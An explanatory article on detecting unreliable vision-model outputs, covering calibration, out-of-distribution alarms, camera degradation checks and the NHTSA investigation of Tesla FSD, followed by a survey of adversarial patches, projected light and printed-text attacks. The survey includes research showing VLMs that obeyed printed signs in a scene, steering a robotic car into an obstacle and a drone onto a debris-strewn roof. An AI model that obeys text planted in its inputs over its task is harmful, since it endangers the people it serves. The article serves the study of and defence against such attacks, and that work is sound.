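A person driving into low sun notices the glare and slows down, but a camera still delivers an image and a recognition model still turns it into an answer in the usual format. A device therefore needs a separate check to detect unreliable answers. It can examine the model's confidence, compare the image with the training data, compare several answers, or test the camera directly. The check must finish early enough for someone to act on the result.

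### Confidence and calibration

The cheapest check uses the confidence score that most models already produce. Besides discarding single answers below a threshold, a device can treat a run of low scores as a sign of trouble. (The boxes that vision-language models return usually carry no score, so this check is not available for them.) In a calibrated model, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. A tester sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence and computes

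ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, accuracyₘ is the share of them that are right, and confidenceₘ is their average score. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections:

| Scores in the bin | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
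| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.10, so the scores are off by ten percentage points on average, and here they are always too high. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If two categories have raw scores of 4 and 1, the model's confidence in the higher one is 95%. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 82%. The developer picks the constant that fits best on held-back images, so the fix works well only if those images resemble the ones the device captures in use.

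A model can have a low ECE and still be badly overconfident in some conditions. Suppose that 2% of a car's detections happen in glare, where the model's average confidence is 96% but only 40% of its answers are right, and that the model is perfectly calibrated the rest of the time. Its ECE is then only 0.02 × 0.56, or about 0.011. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 80% and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. For a detector, ECE also leaves out missed cars, because it covers only the boxes that the model drew.

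Results from 2026 suggest that a model's confidence is informative but too weak to rely on alone. In the recapture test by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, the fifth of the images on which the model was least confident contained more than a fifth of the later failures, but nearly two thirds of the failures on prints came from the other images. In the exposure test by Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, choosing photographs by confidence did slightly worse than ordinary auto-exposure.

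### Why a model can be confident and wrong

Part of the explanation is in how a classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities. The standard formula, called softmax, gives category *k* the probability

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where *z*ₖ is the raw score for that category and the sum runs over all of them. Take the drone that knows only birds, trees and power lines. If a clear photograph of a bird gets raw scores of 3, −1 and −2, the model's confidence in "bird" is 97.6%. If a kite gets −5, −9 and −10, the confidence in "bird" is also 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The kite resembles nothing on the list, but it resembles a bird more than the other two. Many detectors score each category separately, so that all the scores can be low, but a kite that shares enough features with birds will still get a high one.

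Training can also make a model overconfident. The usual penalty for an example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing probabilities towards 100% even after the model gets every training image right. The penalty doesn't reward the model for being unsure about images outside the training set. Shortcuts can also cause misplaced confidence. A model that has learned to identify an animal by the grass behind it can be just as confident when the animal on the grass is a camel.

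### Recognising unfamiliar images

One remedy, the energy score, uses information that softmax discards. It is based on the logarithm of Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), which is about 3.0 for the bird and −5.0 for the kite, so a threshold at zero would separate them. Other methods compare the network's internal summary of an image with those of training images, and flag the image if its nearest neighbours are far away. Both approaches depend on the network responding differently to unfamiliar things. If it has learned to ignore the features that distinguish a kite from a bird, it will respond to both in the same way, and neither approach will flag the kite.

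Researchers usually report two measures. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

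A method can score well on these measures and still be unusable as an alarm. If a method has an FPR95 of 30% and one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then out of 100,000 frames it flags 70 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so under 1.4% of its alarms are real. At 30 frames a second, it would raise a false alarm more than once a second. A designer can try to filter out false alarms by requiring the flag to persist for half a second, but a car on a motorway covers 15 metres in that time, and false flags tend to come in runs because successive frames look alike.

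A detector may also cope well with an unfamiliar object, such as a kind of snowplough that was absent from its training data, and fail on a familiar one, such as an ordinary car seen through a dirty lens. *OODBench* found different patterns of accuracy loss, so a developer who tunes an alarm on difficult images cannot assume that it will work on unfamiliar ones.

### Comparing answers

A device can run several models, or one model on several versions of an image, and treat disagreement as a warning. Two detectors that each miss 5% of pedestrians would both miss the same pedestrian only once in 400 times if their errors were independent, but errors on the same image rarely are. In GlassGround's photographs from the Aria Gen 1 glasses in direct sun, at least 70% of the targets were missed by both the retrained UI-Venus and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When models have to point somewhere, their wrong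 answers may land in different places and expose the problem, but when two detectors both fail to detect an object, there is no disagreement to warn the device.

A system can avoid some of this by comparing what it detects over time. A car that was 60 metres ahead a moment ago cannot have vanished, so if its track ends without the car turning off or moving behind something, the detector has probably lost it. This doesn't help with an object that the detector never found. Comparing different kinds of sensor is more powerful because they fail for different reasons, which is a large part of the argument for radar.

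### Checking the camera itself

A direct check asks whether the image could contain the evidence at all, which often takes no object recognition. Glare leaves a patch of pixels at their maximum value. Dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the rest of the scene moves. Fog lowers contrast with distance, roughly according to

contrast at distance *d* = original contrast × exp(−*βd*)

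where *β* measures how thick the fog is. By convention, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, about 3/*β*. If *β* is 0.03 per metre, visibility is 100 metres, and a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast. Software can estimate *β* from things whose appearance it knows, such as lane markings at several distances, and work out how far the camera can see.

A device that detects poor visibility may be able to fix the problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road safety regulator to Tesla, notes that a car can often clear rain with its wipers and light up darkness with its headlights, and may be able to adjust its exposure for bright light. The letter uses "reduced visibility conditions" only for conditions the car cannot correct. In those conditions, a driver-assistance system depends on degradation detection, which checks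 whether its sensors can still see well enough for the system to operate.

### The US investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Tesla's cars used cameras and radar until mid-2021. The company then began moving to cameras alone and sent out a degradation detection system in a software update. In October 2024, the regulator NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 into about 2.4 million vehicles. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), listed four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD active had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. According to CBS News, that crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023 and involved a 2021 Model Y.

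NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, with one death and one injury, by the time the evaluation closed on 18 March 2026. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Vehicle detection and the check on it therefore failed together, which is especially dangerous for a driver who relies on both.

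Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

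On the same day, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and six more incidents that may be related. The agency is concerned about both the original system and the updated one, although in March it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In 2024, it described the alleged defect as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In 2026, it narrowed this to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Under the newer wording, being unable to see through fog is not necessarily a defect, but continuing without warning the driver may be.

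### How early a warning has to come

NHTSA has not published how many seconds before each crash the alert came, but simple mechanics shows how many a driver needs. For a car moving at speed *v* towards something stationary, with a driver who takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a reaction of 1.5 seconds takes 45 metres, and braking at 7 m/s² takes another 64. The warning must therefore come about 109 metres before the obstacle, which is 3.6 seconds ahead at that speed. A later warning leaves the driver with surprisingly little:

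| Warning before impact, at constant speed | Distance left for braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0 m | 108 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 15 m | 95 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 30 m | 79 km/h |
| 3.0 s | 45 m | 59 km/h |
| 3.5 s | 60 m | 28 km/h |

These figures assume a dry road and an alert driver. An inattentive driver who takes three seconds to react needs 5.1 seconds of warning. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², even an alert driver needs 5.3 seconds. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving ahead at a steady 20 m/s, an alert driver on a dry road needs a gap of only about 22 metres.

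The system also cannot wait for an obstacle to appear before warning the driver, because in these conditions the car may never detect one. It has to give the warning when the distance the cameras can see falls below the stopping distance. In fog with 80 metres of visibility, the driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond can stop in time only from about 88 km/h or less, so a system travelling at 108 km/h should already have slowed down or handed over control. Sudden glare is harder to handle. If the car is travelling at 108 km/h and a stopped car 90 metres ahead is still undetected when the sun hits the lens, even an instant warning comes too late to avoid a collision, although it would cut the impact speed to 59 km/h.

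A real check takes up some of this time. The July 2026 letter asks Tesla how long it takes from when an obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it, from then to the alert, and from the alert to the system switching off. If a check waits one second to be sure that the glare is not a passing flash, the car needs to start it 4.6 seconds ahead instead of 3.6.

### What NHTSA asked, and how Tesla has answered

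Several of the 24 requests in NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 concern how well the degradation check performs. The check has two versions, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For both, NHTSA asks for the sizes of the training and test sets, the number of examples that show fog, glare or dust, and the classification threshold. It evidently regards both versions as trained classifiers. If they are, they can fail in the same ways as the detector they are meant to guard, including on kinds of glare that are rare in their training data.

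They also have the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. The agency asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in reduced visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. On the day of the letter, the agency also closed its older evaluation of unexpected braking in Teslas, Reuters reported. Pressure to reduce needless braking gives a manufacturer a reason to raise its thresholds, and Tesla's answers may show whether it did.

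Drivers can miss even a good alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to see the studies behind that decision. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but they can easily miss a silent yellow message, especially if they aren't looking at the road. In its letter, NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It also asks whether each of 15 public statements overstates what the system can do. One is Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

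Tesla's general defence, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, which covers a separate investigation, is that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not answer the complaint about alerts, because a driver can see the fog without knowing what the cameras have lost in it. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described a technical fix, "direct photon-counting", which, according to NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation from glare. If this means giving the model raw sensor readings, as the name suggests, it could save detail near the sun that normal processing discards. It could not recover light that fog or dust had scattered before it reached the lens.

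Most of Tesla's detailed answers are not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company argues that releasing the material would help competitors improve their technology, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear Tesla's brand. A later response is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

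The answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on photon counting, the individual crashes and the list of driver alerts. The answers about timing and the change from red to yellow were still due in August. The memo, dated 6 August, appears to be the latest public document in the case, and there is no sign of a recall or a closure. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis is usually the last step before a recall or a closure and typically takes up to 18 months, so this one would end by September 2027.

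### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that radar makes a car less safe. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". His argument has some merit. At a distance of 100 metres, a radar that can separate directions only to within 5 degrees blurs together everything across 8.7 metres, which is more than two lanes. It may detect a large stationary object without distinguishing a stopped lorry in the car's lane from a sign beside the road. A car that brakes for every such echo will often brake unnecessarily, but if it ignores them, the radar adds little. Cameras can also read signs, signals and lane markings, which radar cannot, and they cost less than a full set of sensors.

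In principle, though, a second sensor should not make the estimate worse. If a camera and a radar measure the distance to the same object with independent errors of typical size *σ*_c and *σ*_r, the best weighted average has an error *σ* given by

1/*σ*² = 1/*σ*_c² + 1/*σ*_r²

If a camera has an error of 10 metres, adding even a poor radar with an error of 20 metres reduces the combined error to 8.9 metres. The formula assumes that both sensors are measuring the same object and that the software knows how large each error is. A coarse radar often measures a different object from the camera, and when glare goes undetected, the software doesn't know how large the camera's error is. Musk's claim is therefore about how well software can combine the data, and it becomes weaker as radar resolution improves. A radar with a resolution of 1 degree has a blur of 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres,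 about the width of a car. Musk conceded in the same messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek, which has long criticised Tesla's approach, replies that such radars are now common.

Radar's physical advantages are greatest in the conditions under investigation. Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog that scatters visible light. Sun glare does not affect it. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark and copes better with low sun than a camera does, but fog and smoke scatter its pulses too. A system with more sensors still needs to detect degradation, as a recall by the robotaxi company Zoox over smoke indicates, but the extra sensors make detection easier, because a radar echo from a lane that looks empty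 on camera is a warning that a sensor may be degraded.

There is less evidence from real driving than either side suggests. The nine crashes show that a camera-only system failed in glare, fog and dust without adequate warning, but not how often the same cars would have crashed with radar. Nobody has published crash rates per mile in poor visibility for the two designs. Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD is far safer than human driving. A June letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, calls the statistics behind this claim "misleading and incomplete". Even reliable statistics of this kind would not show whether radar makes FSD safer, because they compare FSD with human drivers.

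Some of the missing evidence may be in Tesla's files. Electrek reports that engineers tried to talk Musk out of removing radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras. During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras alone. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras missed, but its contents are not public, and the title is weak evidence for that. In the July letter, NHTSA also asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would be more useful than the title, because anyone could compare them with the 109 metres that a driver at 108 km/h needs to stop.

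## Inputs made to deceive recognition systems

An adversarial input is one made to deceive a recognition system. It may be a photograph that looks unaltered, a patterned shirt, a patch of projected light or a sign with a few words on it. An attacker can search for the most damaging change and keep trying until one works. These inputs often succeed in laboratories, but results on products are much more mixed. In the largest test on commercial cars, most attacks failed, but a few worked every time.

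### Why a small change can flip an answer

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss *L*, a number that is large when the model's output *f*(*x*) for an image *x* is far from the correct label *y*. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss as large as possible:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, subject to *D*(*x*, *x* + *δ*) ≤ *ε*

Here *δ* is the change to the image, *D* measures how different the changed image is from the original (for example, by the largest change to any pixel), and *ε* is the largest difference the attacker allows. This attack is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, such as a speed limit sign instead of a stop sign. Targeted attacks are harder because only one wrong answer counts as a success.

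A barely visible change to an image can deceive a recognition system because small changes to the image's many brightness values add up. For example, an imaginary model looks for pedestrians in images of 640 by 640 pixels. With three colours per pixel, each image has about 1.23 million brightness values between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.0001 or −0.0001 and adds up the results. One image gets a score of 1, which the model converts to a 73% probability of a pedestrian. If an attacker changes every value by 0.01, always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 1.23 and the probability drops to 44%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.001, so a model that tolerates random noise very well can still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

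A real network behaves much like a weighted sum when the changes to its input are very small. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an early and efficient attack that uses this approximation to compute the change in a single step.

### Attacks with and without access to the model

The calculation requires the model's weights, since the attacker has to know which way to change each pixel. Researchers call an attack with this access white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights and may see only the model's final answer. The attacker usually designs the input on a different model and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model.

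An input designed to fool one recognition system does not reliably fool another. Morgulis and colleagues used their own classifiers to design altered speed limit signs, and initially expected fewer than 5% to work on the sign recognition system of a production car. They still found signs that consistently fooled the car as it drove past.

White-box results are best treated as close to the worst case. That case is realistic for some devices, because their manufacturers build open models into glasses or robots, and anyone can download the weights of those models. A determined attacker may also buy the product and extract its model.

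### How a pattern survives printing and a change of angle

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* that a deceptive pattern is much less effective when printed and photographed than when applied directly to an image file, because colours shift and fine detail disappears. Distance, angle and lighting also change as a car approaches. One earlier attack they describe worked only within 5 metres, which a moving car covers in less than half a second.

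The standard remedy is to optimise the average result over many simulated views instead of the result for one image:

maximise the average of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x* + *δ*)), *y*) over random transformations *t*

Each *t* might tilt, shrink, blur or darken the image. Suppose one pattern fools a model 95% of the time from the front and 5% from the side, and another fools it 70% of the time from both. If half the views are from the front and half from the side, the first fools the model 50% of the time on average and the second 70%, so the optimisation will select the second.

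Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, measured how much averaging over viewpoints helps when the pattern is projected light. A pattern optimised for one viewpoint fooled classifiers in 51% of tests from new viewpoints, compared with 79% for a pattern optimised for nine.

A simulation can overstate how well an attack works on physical objects. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization Framework* (2026) reports a test of patterned film on 1:18 scale model cars. The attack success rates were 66% to 73% for three groups of recognition models, lower than in simulation. The paper attributes most of the decline to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

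Robust patterns also tend to be conspicuous, because a camera rarely preserves very subtle changes. An attacker usually has to choose between a pattern that people will not notice and one that works reliably.

### Printed patches on people

An adversarial patch may look as strange as the attacker likes, but it covers only a small area. Such patches have threatened pedestrian detectors for years. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era*, tested whether compact VLMs are safer. They compared six detectors with five VLMs of up to about 3 billion parameters, small enough for a portable device. For each model, they optimised a separate patch with full access to the weights and placed it over the middle of a person in each of 331 photographs. They added the patches digitally and did not print or photograph any, so the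 results show how vulnerable the models are but not how often a patch printed on a real shirt would work.

Any patch hides part of the person, which can cause a miss by itself. To separate this from the effect of the pattern, Liang and colleagues repeated the test with a plain grey patch of the same size. They then calculated a conditional attack success rate (cASR):

cASR = failures with the adversarial patch, among images where the model finds the person despite the grey patch / all images where the model finds the person despite the grey patch

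Suppose a model finds the person in 80 of 100 images with the grey patch, and the adversarial patch makes it fail on 40 of those 80. The cASR is then 50%. If the model also fails on the other 20 images with the adversarial patch, the plain failure rate is 60%, but that includes 20 failures that can't be attributed to the pattern because they also occurred with the grey patch.

The cASR ranged from 18.2% to 78.3% for the detectors and from 9.2% to 57.7% for the VLMs. Because these ranges overlap, replacing a detector with a VLM could make a device safer or more vulnerable, depending on the two models.

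Even a single VLM's rate can change a lot with the wording of the request. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest rate, 9.2%, but rewording the request for the person's location raised it to 42.7% with the same patch. Rewording the request to InternVL3-2B lowered its rate from 57.7% to 28.0%. A device maker would have to test the exact wording its product uses.

Liang and colleagues also divided the failures into three types: the model returns no box, a box on the patch, or a box elsewhere. They repeated the test on 999 street images from Waymo's cars, which differ from the photographs they had used to optimise the patches. These are the results for seven of the models, as percentages of the images on which the model passed the grey-patch test:

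| Model | All failures: photographs | All failures: Waymo | No box: photographs | No box: Waymo | On patch: photographs | On patch: Waymo | Elsewhere: photographs | Elsewhere: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 78.3 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| YOLO-World (detector) | 18.2 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 22.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector) | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.4 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 36.7 |
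| InternVL3-2B (VLM) | 57.7 | 35.4 | 56.7 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 29.5 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B (VLM) | 55.2 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (VLM) | 20.1 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 18.7 | 38.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 (VLM) | 9.2 | 9.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.3 |

The type of failure depends largely on how a model outputs its answer. Most detectors discard boxes with low scores, so a patch that lowers the score removes the box. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B start each location with a special marker, and a patch that makes the marker unlikely has the same effect. Qwen3-VL-2B nearly always gives coordinates, which it writes as ordinary text, so the patch can only move the box. All the patches in this test were designed to make the person disappear, and an attack designed to move boxes might do much better against models like Qwen3-VL-2B.

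On the Waymo images, several models that had mostly returned no box began to return wrong ones. For InternVL3-2B, failures with no box fell from 56.7% to 4.6%, while failures with a box elsewhere rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. This result is based on only 305 images, because the model found few of the Waymo pedestrians even without a patch. Liang and colleagues consider wrong boxes more dangerous because later software receives a normal-looking answer, whereas a missing box reveals that something has failed.

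That is convincing for a robot asked to find a person who is certainly there, but less so for a car. Most stretches of road contain no pedestrian, so an empty answer is normal, and the car will drive on. A box also counts as elsewhere if its IoU with the person is below 0.5. A box around someone's legs could therefore count as elsewhere, though a car would probably still brake for it. The three-way split is useful, but which type of failure is worst depends on what the device does with the answer.

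The data suggest that patches can become less effective against newer detectors. Some of the photographs show people in shirts with patterns that other researchers had optimised against older detectors. Each of the eleven models found at least 95% of those people.

### Projected light

An attacker can project a pattern onto an object without touching it, then remove the evidence by switching off the projector. Han and colleagues projected faint patterns onto objects in five indoor scenes and photographed each from 20 viewpoints not used in the optimisation. Three classifiers gave a wrong answer in 74.9% of cases. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer, it succeeded in 32.0% of cases. The best earlier methods they tested reached 58.3% and 18.8%.

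These are good results for an attack that is hard to see, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The team first photographed each scene from 18 positions under several projected patterns, then ran computations for about 45 minutes to an hour. In the only scene with listed distances, the camera was 63 to 75 centimetres from the object. The attack was also tested on classifiers, not on detectors in a moving vehicle.

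Daylight is probably the greatest obstacle outdoors. A 3,000-lumen projector lighting one square metre adds about 3,000 lux, while a sunny afternoon can easily supply ten times that. The method is therefore more plausible against an indoor robot or a fixed camera than against a car at noon. (A malicious app in a headset could add misleading virtual objects without a projector, but it would deceive the wearer and not the recognition model.)

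### Words in the scene

Written words can mislead a VLM without any computed pattern. Many VLMs use an image encoder like CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions to represent matching images and texts with similar lists of numbers. To label an object, software compares the list for the image with the list for each possible caption and picks the closest. The encoder also responds to words in the image, so an image of a mug with "bottle" written on it may match "bottle" more closely than "mug".

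Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues collected 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading words to measure this effect (*SCAM*, 2025). The words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models, according to Iranmanesh and Liu (*Not What You Asked For*, 2026).

It is unclear whether larger models are safer. Westerhoff and colleagues found that VLMs with larger language models were less vulnerable. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) reports that smaller models were less vulnerable, even though they could read the embedded text well. But SCAM, the test from Westerhoff and colleagues, uses words that name the wrong object, while the other test uses text written as an instruction. A larger model may be better at distinguishing an object from its label and also more likely to follow instructions wherever they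 appear. Both papers are from 2025, so neither covers the best current models.

An instruction in the scene is especially dangerous when a VLM controls a vehicle. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed an obstacle in front of a small robotic car, so that the correct command was to stop, and then added printed signs telling it to go on. The VLM gave the wrong command this often:

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign to the side |
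|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In its written reasoning, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue. It had recognized the obstacle correctly but chose the wrong information to act on. A more accurate vision model would therefore not have helped. Better text recognition may make the problem worse, since Burbano and colleagues attribute the signs' greater success on GPT-4o to its better text recognition.

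In a simulated emergency landing, a similar sign diverted a drone to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. Not every sign worked, and the researchers had to search for effective wording and colours. GPT-4o is long out of date, so these rates may not apply to newer models.

Iranmanesh and Liu attacked a household robot in simulated homes by adding stickers with the name of the requested object. The robot stores object labels in a three-dimensional map, so one misreading could misdirect it long after the sticker was out of view. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%), and in some cases the robot picked up the wrong object and delivered it. The standard version of this robot uses a detector that does not compare images with text as CLIP does, so the researchers added CLIP to make the attack possible. They also kept only 59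 of 1,199 trials, those in which they could clearly attribute a failure to the stickers. The result points to a weakness in one design and does not estimate how often household robots would fail.

Text can also delay an answer without changing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words in a scene that make a robot's VLM reason for longer than necessary.

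### Do attacks work on cars that people can buy?

A commercial car differs from a laboratory model in that its model is secret, its camera does its own processing, and other software decides what to do with each detection. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) notes that in research on complete driving systems, attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time sometimes had no effect on how the vehicle drove.

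The most informative test on real cars is reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025. The researchers tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 on the roof of a car park. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs, giving five functions to attack. The researchers chose three published methods of using stickers to hide signs from recognition systems and designed each attack on two research models, for 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph.

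In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two combinations hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transferring those attacks between research models.

The published success rates poorly predicted which attacks would work. The two successful combinations used methods with published transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. The third method, by Jia and colleagues, had a published rate of 89.8% and had fooled a 2021 car in its developers' own test, but it failed on all four cars here.

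These results offer limited reassurance. Each combination had only three runs, so an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild the attacks from their descriptions, because the original code was not public. An attacker who targeted one car and kept adjusting the stickers might succeed more often. Owners cannot find out whether they have the vulnerable car, because the researchers withheld its name and approval rules generally do not include attack tests.

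### How remembering a sign changes the odds

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location, however long that takes. This may explain part of the gap. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

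This makes a sign harder to hide, because one correct detection is enough to defeat the attack. It makes a sign easier to fake, because one false detection is enough for the attack to succeed. If a car has *m* separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack works with probability *p* at each one, independently of the others, then

probability of hiding a real sign = *p*ᵐ

probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

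At 40 km/h, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in 2.7 seconds, enough for ten detections of about a quarter of a second each. An attack that hides the sign must work at every detection, so a 90% chance at each gives an overall probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An attack that fakes a sign needs to work only once, so a 10% chance at each detection gives an overall probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The faking attack is therefore nearly twice as likely to work on the road, although it looks far weaker in a frame-by-frame test.

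Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas, with a different success rate at each distance, to the three hiding attacks. Even when the attacker had full access to the model, the estimated success rates fell from 57%, 87% and 48% per frame to 7%, 45% and 5% per sign. The method with the 87% rate can also fake signs, with an estimated success rate of 88%. Most of the published attacks on cars that they reviewed are meant to hide signs, so researchers may have concentrated on the harder task.

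The independence assumption is a serious simplification, because successive frames show the same sticker in nearly the same light. At the extreme, if a pattern works either at every moment or never, the ten-moment example gives 90% for hiding and 10% for faking, and memory makes no difference. If errors tend to occur together, the true figures lie between these and those for independent errors. In the car tests, each combination gave the same result in all three runs. This would fit patterns that either always or never work on a given car, but three runs are too few to tell.

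Memory also cannot be the whole explanation, because the car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that the stickers fooled was one of the three that remembered them.

### Consumer drones

Camera drones that follow a person have proved easier to fool. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas. Such a drone typically judges its distance from the size of the box its software draws around the person, and moves to keep that size constant. If the pattern makes the software draw the box around only part of the umbrella, the person seems to be moving away, and the drone flies closer. When the box shrinks to half its proper height, the drone has to halve its distance, for instance from 12 metres to 6, to restore the original size.

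The researchers tested three consumer drones in ten flights each, without access to their software. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres in six flights, close enough for a net gun, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which normally follow at about 2 metres, came close enough to crash in six and eight flights respectively. Transfer was a limitation here too, since only one of the umbrella patterns worked on these drones, though it worked on all three.

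Researchers ran all these tests on cars and drones, and in both recent studies they warned the manufacturers. The tests show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen in ordinary use. Attacks would be hard to count, since a driver may not notice that the car has missed a sign and, as Burbano and colleagues point out, an attacker who uses a removable display can delete the message afterwards. Some attacks may not be malicious. Xie and colleagues note that someone could use the umbrella against a stalker's drone.

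### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training process. For each training image, the developer computes a change that increases the loss and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image:

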